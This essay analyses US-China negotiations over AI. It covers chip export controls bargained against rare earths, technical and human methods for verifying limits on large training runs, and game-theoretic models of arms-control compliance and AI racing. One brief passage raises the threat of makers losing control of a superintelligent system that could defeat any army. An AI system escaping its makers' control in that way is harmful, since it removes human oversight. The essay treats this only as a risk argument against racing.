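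Inspectors inside a command post would not do much better. They could see that the software required an officer's approval, but the army could install a different version after they left. They would also learn how Chinese forces find and choose targets, which no military wants to show a rival. Even the officer's presence proves little, because if the software generates 300 targets an hour, the officer has 12 seconds for each and may approve them all without judging any. Records of what officers saw and how often they refused would be better evidence, but the army keeps those records and could alter them.

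A promise of human control is harder to verify because a country can break it without building or moving anything. China could tell from outside which mode the THAAD radar in South Korea was using, and finding one SS-20 would have exposed a breach of the INF Treaty.

A promise to keep humans in control would also be more tempting to break in a fast conventional battle. A president loses little by keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons rather than delegating it to AI. In a fast conventional battle, a side that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't, and each commander would have to guess whether the other was waiting.

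### Trump on keeping the lead

Trump made clear after the September summit that he did not want the talks to slow American companies down. CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. He put the American lead at a year or a year and a half and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

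Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi again called for "communication and coordination" on safety risks, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

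Trump's worry is reasonable for some limits. If both countries stopped at the level American models have reached now, China would catch up within a year or two, by Trump's figures. A rule that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead for longer. An incident channel would hardly affect the lead, which may explain why Trump accepted one.

The two governments have also agreed that they want a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but they understand the phrase differently. Beijing takes it to include keeping competition within "proper limits", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. China could therefore claim that new American restrictions on technology break the understanding, while Washington could say that the restrictions are unrelated to it.

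### Chips for rare earths

Washington has been more willing to bargain over chips than over AI itself. Advanced AI needs compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running models. American companies design the best of these chips, and the United States restricts their sale to China.

In Lima, Xi complained about the restrictions. Sullivan replied that they covered a very small part of trade with China and were "squarely focused" on national security. Neither government's account suggests that Biden offered to relax them in return for anything.

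Trump's administration has eased chip controls in exchange for rare earths. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier export rules. In July it decided to allow the sales again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it had restricted exports of them in response to American tariffs.

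The two countries made a wider deal that autumn. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip makers. The United States agreed to delay a rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies until 10 November 2026 (Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump and Xi Turn Back Clock While China Flexes Its Muscles* argues that China used its leverage to win "notable concessions". In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels".

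In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 by the measure used in US export rules. He said the US government would take 25% of the proceeds but announced no Chinese concession in return.

On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department released a rule that tightened the controls again. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in, say, Malaysia. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading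 its work among them.

Running for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, 750 of these chips could do about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is roughly a tenth of common estimates of the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The rule leaves room for ordinary business use, but a Chinese company would find it hard to train a leading model below the limit.

The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen such a thing, as quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave the rule's expected effective date as 19 November, the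 day Trump met Xi.

### Can a control be both for sale and for security?

The administration responds that it withholds the best chips from China for security reasons and can trade the rest. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, because Trump had taken "a very firm line", and that the new rule had curtailed remote access. He also argued that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions.

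The critics' best evidence is that the administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed the much stronger H200 eight months later. Many members of Congress think the controls are too weak, and some senators want Congress to review licences for sales to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

When reporters asked Trump about Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, he suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. This gave the critics another argument, because such a delay would mean that officials put off a security measure to protect a trade truce. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but Commerce could still have delayed restrictions while it investigated.

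Chinese commentators make a different criticism, that more restrictions will only push China to develop its own chips (Asia Times (2026)). Bessent acknowledged "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to develop its own chips, although he thought Chinese chip makers were many years behind.

Washington's changes of policy may also deter buyers. Suppose a Chinese company would gain 10 from H200s if the supply lasted, but lose 5 if Washington cut it off after the company had built its software around them. Domestic chips would bring a guaranteed gain of 4. If the company puts the chance of a cut-off at 20%, the H200s are worth 7 on average and it buys them. At 50%, they are worth only 2.5 and it buys domestic chips. Each reversal makes another cut-off seem more likely, and so makes the next American offer less valuable to China.

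Rented compute would be a safer concession for Washington than the chips themselves, because the United States can cut off a company that rents chips abroad but cannot take back a chip once it is in China. The November rule, for example, gives existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. Yet the administration has restricted renting while still allowing sales of the H200.

Chip controls can still slow China down even if presidents sometimes relax them, as long as the most important chips stay restricted. They are much less reliable as a commitment, because neither Congress nor Beijing can be sure how long a restriction or a relaxation will last. Giving Congress a say over licences would help keep restrictions in place, but it would also make it harder for a president to offer chips in return for a Chinese concession.

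### What is left for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report says they still have to settle planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, but does not mention any further AI agreement. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November.

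China has threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted by NDTV, thinks Beijing should negotiate hard before Miami and avoid new rare-earth controls, which would wreck the truce. Beijing also has reason to hurry, because the Democrats who will control Congress from January are signalling that they want stricter chip controls.

The rule is interim, and the Commerce Department is accepting comments on it until 19 January. Washington could still soften it in return for a concession from China, but critics could then cite it as another security measure given up for trade.

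## How a limit on AI could be checked

Outsiders can observe the training of a large AI model more easily than compliance with a promise of human control, because training occupies thousands of chips for months. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement between the United States and China based on this. Each government would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it began, and let the other side monitor it.

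National law in both countries would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing sites to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly run technical office would compare the records with lists of chips, and could ask for access if they did not match. The two governments would agree in advance which breaches were serious and what the consequences would be.

The agreement would warn each country about what the other was training, but neither would have to train less. Daley thinks this could suit two rivals who both expect the race to continue and fear being surprised. It would not suit a country that believed a big enough lead would be permanent, because signing would alert its rival to that lead. Daley assumes that Washington and Beijing have enough common interest to sign, and asks how they could check each other afterwards.

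### How large a run is

Daley does not name a threshold. Suppose it is 10²⁶ operations, about five times the common estimates for training GPT-4. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of that size takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Finishing it in 100 days requires about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site draws roughly 40 megawatts (MW).

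Satellites should be able to find a site of that size if nobody is hiding it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100 chips. This counts only 1 kilowatt per chip, which would make the example 29 MW. A data centre above that limit has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment of a data centre a tenth of that size looks like a hospital's or a hotel's.

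That limit comes from a single study, which used software to look for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in the study's sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW.

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year, though that figure could easily be wrong. After two years, the same result would take a ninth of the computation, or about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW.

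| Total operations | Chips for 100 days | Power | Would satellites find it if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | Yes |
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ (same result two years later) | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | Very unlikely |

The top and bottom rows are the highest and lowest caps on training in four draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

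How much the shrinking matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If the two governments want warning of each other's most advanced models, they can keep the threshold near the frontier, where runs have been growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months. If the governments want to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, they have to cut the threshold to a third of its level each year, which would bring it below 10 MW after about 15 months.

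A government might also hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Chip production puts a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million. Chip records alone could not rule out a secret run, because a million chips is enough for nearly 35 runs of 29,000 chips each.

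### Declared and undeclared computing

Finding data centres is only part of the task. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide it into four questions:

- Did a company really do the training it declared?
- Does the resulting model follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres also do something undeclared?
- Does the country have large data centres that it never declared?

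Their working paper draws on 18 interviews with specialists but has not had formal peer review. The second question is fairly easy to answer under Daley's agreement, because the rule concerns only the size of a run. It would be much harder if the rule also required the model to be safe.

A government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors have a 95% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, they will catch a careful cheat about 30% of the time, even if they raise the first figure to 99%.

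Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, each of which could in principle answer all four questions.

| Method | What it could show | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | Partly, but current versions are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Not in the strongest form, which needs redesigned hardware |
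| Power meters and other sensors | Whether a site did more work than its owner declared | Simple sensors do, but reliable ways to interpret them do not |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about and choose to report | Yes, in other fields |
| Interviews | Violations that staff reveal by accident or by contradicting each other | Yes, in other fields |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret projects and false declarations | Yes, but its success rate against AI projects is unknown |

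Security features could make a chip start only with approved software, which would then sign a record of the code and data the chip processed. Inspectors could check the signature without seeing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used some of this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined.

A treaty would strain these features far more than a pilot among willing partners would. Intel has reported that 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies were discovered in 2024. Washington and Beijing would each also have to trust chips that the other had designed or controlled. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

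Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these difficulties. The two governments could design them together, take some apart to look for hidden functions, and attach them to chips already in use. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Recording all of it would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips.

Power meters are simpler, but they show only how hard the chips are working, so they need a second check. The company would supply snapshots saved during training, and a trusted computer would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether the results roughly match. The inspecting country would supply and operate the computer, while the inspected country would control what information left the room.

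Meters also have a margin of error. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% error is 5,000 chips. That is far fewer than the 29,000 needed for the original run, but more than the 3,200 that might be enough to repeat it two years later.

The methods that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project of similar size would have many possible informants. But a government could restrict the project to a small group of loyal staff, and AI systems are taking over more of the work. An engineer in China would also take a serious risk by reporting to an office partly run by Americans. Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between inspectors and staff, presumably so that talking to an inspector would not make anyone look like an informant.

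If each of the six methods had a 30% chance of detecting a violation and they worked independently, at least one would detect it 88% of the time. But a small, loyal team would weaken all three of the methods that rely on people at once. Counting those three as one reduces the figure to 76%. If the technical methods are also not ready, it falls to 30%.

### What is ready in 2026

The most recent assessment suggests that most of the technical methods are not ready. Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods on a four-step scale, from usable now to speculative, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are among the least developed.

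Cloud companies' billing records can already be used to check a limit on AI. They show which chips a customer rented and for how long, but they do not cover a laboratory's own data centres or show one customer's total use across several providers. Software can also distinguish AI training from other computing by how much power and network capacity each uses, and it was right 95% of the time in tests on ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

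Even if customers are honest, 95% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so about five in six flags would be false. Inspectors could use the flags to decide where to look, but not to accuse anyone.

The most helpful method would be a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work started in 2026, enough chips would therefore have meters between about late 2031 and 2034.

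If methods improved threefold every year, the 29,000-chip run would need only about 70 chips after five and a half years. Extrapolating that far is shaky, but it helps explain the appeal of the meters. A satellite cannot find 70 chips, but a meter works the same way however many chips are used. The weak point would be older chips without meters.

Ansari also warns that the few companies now making advanced chips may lose their dominance by the time the meters arrive or soon after, which would make it harder to get a meter into every new chip. Ansari's proposed security standard is at least realistic, because it would accept a meter that someone could break as long as the damage showed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses a similar standard.

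### Where the chips are

New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. China's own chip factories would have to accept inspectors too, or stop production.

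American export controls could provide a practical test of ways to check a limit on AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. It rates visits to data centres as highly effective but intrusive, and checks on shipping documents as not very effective. Video inspections fall in between. They are cheaper than visits but easier to fake.

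They also rate highly a newer method, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Nobody has to enter the building, but the chip has to be switched on and connected, so the method shows little about chips that are being shipped or stored.

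Visits are not foolproof either. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China, partly by deceiving inspectors. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls is also short of money and modern technology. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking.

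For Daley's agreement, location checks would help mainly with lists of chips. They could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was still in or near Malaysia, but not what it was computing. Inspectors would need servers nearby to tell whether a chip was in one Chinese city or another. China would presumably want the same checks on chips in the United States, which American export controls do not cover.

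### Models in use

Limits on deployment are harder to check than limits on training, because a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each taking up one byte. Training it takes 29,000 chips in this example, but the finished file is only one terabyte, so a copy can run on 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. One of the draft agreements would monitor any group of more than about 16 chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten find that even 100 chips have no distinctive outward sign.

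Copies of an AI model are harder to count than missiles. A factory has to build each missile separately, so inspectors who watch one being destroyed know there is one fewer. Inspectors who watch a company delete a copy of a model learn nothing about how many others exist. Finding a forbidden copy would prove a violation, but inspectors could never be sure they had found the last one.

Inspectors could take a sample of answers from a declared model that runs on thousands of chips, then run the same questions through the model on a trusted computer to confirm that the declared model produced the answers. The comparison would have to allow for small differences, because a model can give slightly different results when it runs twice. Inspectors could also confirm that the company had tested this version before releasing it and that the required filters were on. If the agreement called for a halt,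 they could check that the declared sites had stopped running the model.

None of this would reveal what another copy of the model was doing in a laboratory or a military headquarters. Testing the public version from outside would not reveal it either, and a dishonest company might recognise the test and change the answers. Baker and colleagues think that chip features or network taps might eventually allow inspectors to confirm that a model stayed encrypted except on monitored chips. This monitoring would have to start before anyone made an unmonitored copy.

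Inspectors would also need to know how to interpret the test results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

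Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for arms control on AI, and point to confidence-building measures, which increase openness without setting limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 is one such measure.

### Research on a few chips

Daley's agreement would not restrict research, but research makes training runs smaller. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check a ban on some of this research. The paper's framework is a draft agreement, which Scher co-wrote, to halt the development of superintelligence.

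The main difficulty is detecting small experiments. An earlier study found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations. That is a hundred-thousandth of the run in the example. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

The task is easier because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. It also helps that fairly few people can do this work, perhaps tens of thousands. Many of Scher's 28 possible checks therefore focus on people and their employers. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as American government inspectors have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Governments could also pay informants, as the American financial regulator does. It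 has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

Some of the 28 are not ready, and Scher accepts that others may prove undesirable. Monitoring software on researchers' work computers, for example, would be considerably intrusive. Watching people would also become less useful if AI systems took over the research, because copies of a program are harder to find than scientists. But close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people.

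A ban could help even if some research continued. Scher guesses that criminalizing this research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If a ban slowed improvement from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the number of chips needed for the run in the example would take about two years and seven months to fall from 29,000 to 10,000, instead of about a year.

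### Technology that armies and industry share

All these checks would take place in an industry that serves armed forces, intelligence agencies and ordinary businesses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 military technologies to see how such overlap affects arms control. They asked how easily outsiders can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry use it.

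Inspectors have to go inside nuclear plants because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But the plants are isolated from other industries, so a visitor learns little there about the country's aircraft or tanks. This helps explain why many states accepted inspection.

Technologies whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and which are widely used, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Satellites entered it in the 1970s. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify that the shuttle was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft closely enough to verify a ban could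 reveal too much about other American systems.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. That judgement seems too strong for Daley's agreement. They found only five technologies in the dead zone, and rival governments had other reasons to refuse agreements on some of them. They were also writing mainly about military AI systems, where the evidence of the software's purpose is in its code. A large training run is much easier to recognise than the purpose of such software.

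But Daley's agreement does not avoid the second problem. The same chips may be used for commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a declared run could learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power, where its shortages are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

Governments may be able to reduce this overlap. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles, which made a missile freeze hard to verify. By the early 1970s its missiles were mostly in silos, and its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. If both countries did their largest training runs at sites with no military work, inspectors would be less likely to see military secrets. Both governments would have to pay for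 the separation, and companies would lose some flexibility.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour instead of possession. Other countries could then watch for the effects of an action without inspecting the software behind it. But they would discover a violation only after the damage was done, whereas Daley's agreement is meant to give warning.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

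Even a technically good verification system might not satisfy both governments. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept rather than the result of a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

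Daley expects similar arguments about how large an undeclared AI run inspectors must be able to find, how reliably and how soon. He also argues that the problems would reinforce each other. A country that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying.

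Better AI could make this cycle worse. Software that is good at spotting a forbidden run may also be good at extracting other secrets from the same data. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from today's data using future software.

The cycle is plausible, but Daley does not measure how strong it is. Better equipment does not always make it worse. The X-ray machine at the Soviet missile factory made the INF Treaty easier to accept, because it gave American inspectors more certainty without showing them the whole missile.

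Daley wants AI monitoring to work in much the same way, and calls this property "filterability". The equipment would reveal as little as possible beyond whether the inspected country was complying, and that country could check what the equipment had collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that such leaks could be controlled across a whole agreement against a government determined to spy.

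He also wants a fair way to test claims that someone could cheat. The two sides would agree in advance which threats to test, disclose who paid for the work and have independent groups repeat it. A panel that both sides trusted could handle the sensitive tests and publish its conclusions, with their range of uncertainty, but not its methods. Opponents could still object to the agreement, but they would find it harder to present every imaginable trick as proof that verification was hopeless.

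The checks would also have to be fast. If inspectors discover an undeclared 100-day training run on day 20, the other government has 80 days to respond before it ends. By day 101 the model already exists, and someone may have copied it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with extra inspections and could extend to suspending access to markets.

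Governments can test monitoring equipment before they have a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. That would be far too long for AI, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that laboratories, chip makers and scientists could start unofficially, or that each country could start alone.

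## When a state would keep an AI limit it could break

A limit on AI can hold even if inspectors miss some violations, but they must catch enough that a government expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. Coe and Vaynman used a mathematical model of two rival states to work out how much detection is enough, and compared the model's predictions with arms talks from the 1920s to the Iraq War.

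### The model

States A and B have a dispute that they settle again in every round. A can offer B a share of what they are disputing, or take a costly action such as an attack, sanctions or a military build-up. If B accepts the offer, it decides in secret whether to spend money on developing a new weapon. If B develops the weapon, A learns of it at once and has to offer B more from then on. If B tries and fails, A may still detect the attempt.

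Without a deal, B keeps trying to build the weapon, and A either tolerates this or acts to stop it. Both outcomes waste resources. Under a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it sees no sign of cheating. If A relies only on its own satellites and spies, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- δ is the value today of one unit that arrives next round.
- λ is the chance that one round of secret arming produces the weapon.
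- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the deal saves the two states together, by sparing them the cost of arming or conflict.
- k is what one round of arming costs B.
- W is what B can expect from the future once it has the weapon.
- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal ends.

The right side is B's expected gain from one round of cheating. The left side is the largest reward A can offer B, multiplied by the chance that B loses it. B loses the reward if A detects the attempt, and also if the weapon works, because A then learns of it anyway.

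Suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, W − V = 5 and S = 1. The right side is then −0.1 + (0.95 × 0.1 × 5), or 0.375. If A detects 20% of failed attempts, the left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 0.266, so B would cheat and no deal is possible. If A detects 80%, the left side is 0.779 and B does better by complying. In this example, A needs to detect about 33% of failed attempts for B to comply.

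The model assumes that A never sees cheating where there is none. That assumption is optimistic for AI, because the software described earlier for spotting training runs could raise five false alarms for every correct one. If A punished B for false alarms, B would have less reason to comply.

### When inspectors learn too much

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in, but the inspectors may learn things that would help A in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a security requirement. The deal must give A at least as much as it could get by using what it has learned against B, and give B at least as much as it could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. If these two amounts add up to more than there is to share, no deal is possible.

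In the example, the dispute is worth 20 in total, counting all future rounds. Suppose A could get 14 from a conflict and B could get 5, with the remaining 1 destroyed. B would have 10 if it got the weapon. Suppose also that limited inspections raise A's value from a conflict to 14.5, and very intrusive ones to 15.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | A needs | B needs | Total | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
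| From outside only | 20% | 14.0 | 6.4 | 20.4 | No |
| Limited inspections | 80% | 14.5 | 5.4 | 19.9 | Yes |
| Very intrusive inspections | 95% | 15.0 | 5.4 | 20.4 | No |

Very intrusive inspections catch nearly every attempt to break the limit, but they make A too dangerous to let in. The deal can survive only if access raises A's payoff from a conflict by about 0.6 or less.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections gave A no such advantage, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon was. They also show that, without a deal, B keeps inspectors out even though A already knows that B is arming. B does this to protect itself in a conflict, so a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of a secret weapon.

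### Three tests

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, and American officials mistakenly concluded that it was hiding weapons. Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president, was also trying to stay alive. The Central Intelligence Agency had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection would endanger the regime.

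Coe and Vaynman believe the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had carried no such risk. I think that is too confident. Washington had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone, and he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

The second test is the period between the world wars. Without inspections, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because reservists could quickly become soldiers and factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". The French might then have stopped believing that Britain could keep its promise to help defend them against Germany.

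The third test covers the Cold War talks described earlier, in which better satellites made the 1972 missile freeze possible and less revealing inspections did the same for the INF Treaty. As early as 1951, a CIA report recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they include only a handful of negotiations, which Coe and Vaynman chose for their variety. The evidence that inspections were dangerous comes largely from what officials wrote, and an official who dislikes a deal for other reasons can always object to the risk of spying, much as Soviet generals did in the 1980s. The interwar case seems the most convincing to me, because the same governments, in the same years, agreed to limit the weapons they could monitor from outside but failed to limit the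 others.

### Applying the model to AI

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI in this study, so applying their model to AI goes beyond their results. If breaking a limit could bring a state a large and lasting lead, W is high. If AI is improving quickly, a secret project is more likely to succeed before anyone reacts, so λ is high. The table uses their first condition and changes the original example.

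| Case | Detection A needs |
|---|---|
| Original example | 33% |
| W − V rises from 5 to 8 | 66% |
| λ rises from 10% to 20% | 87% |
| W − V rises to 12 | Even 100% is not enough |
| W − V rises to 12 and S rises from 1 to 3 | 29% |

The fourth row seems to contradict the claim that some level of monitoring can always support a deal. Coe and Vaynman avoid this result by assuming that rounds are short, so that B can achieve very little before A responds. This assumption matters a great deal for AI, because if a laboratory could make a decisive advance before its rival could detect the work and agree on a response, even perfect monitoring would not deter it.

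In the last row, the prize is just as large, but the race would cost the two states three times as much, so modest monitoring is enough again. Much of the debate about AI rivalry is over whether W or S is larger.

Coe and Vaynman also note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating changes the balance less. In the same way, a cap that left both countries with strong AI might be easier to keep than a complete halt.

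### Does racing defeat itself?

Some American writers want the United States to race to build superintelligence, or AI far better than people at almost every mental task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind this view but argues that they lead to the opposite conclusion. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

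If both are true, a rival that sees itself losing has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid an attack if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race. It could try to hide the project, but something so large would be very hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

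The other dangers arise if the attempt succeeds. A system that could defeat any army would be a disaster if its makers lost control of it. The military advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, which would leave the makers little time to learn how to control the system. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and legislature.

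Katzke and Futerman therefore think that each government would rather hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

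That result depends on the lone racer's payoff of 2. If the payoff were 9, a government would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back, and if it were 10 or more, racing would always be at least as good as restraint. Katzke and Futerman describe how a rational government might still race. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead.

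They are also hopeful about monitoring, because a project of this kind would need huge data centres and would not have to share them with the armed forces. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such systems with less computation or across many sites.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions how much a state would gain by winning such a race. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best people in every mental field. It argues that a small lead in AGI may not bring military dominance, because a rival with slightly weaker AI could still defend itself. It also argues that a large lead would be hard to keep, because rivals can steal models or sabotage the leader's work.

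The model starts with payoffs that favour racing. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. A revised version lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because racing alone may not bring dominance. A government that is sure its rival will hold back now gains nothing by racing. But if it has any doubt, and its choice does not affect its rival's, it still does better by racing.

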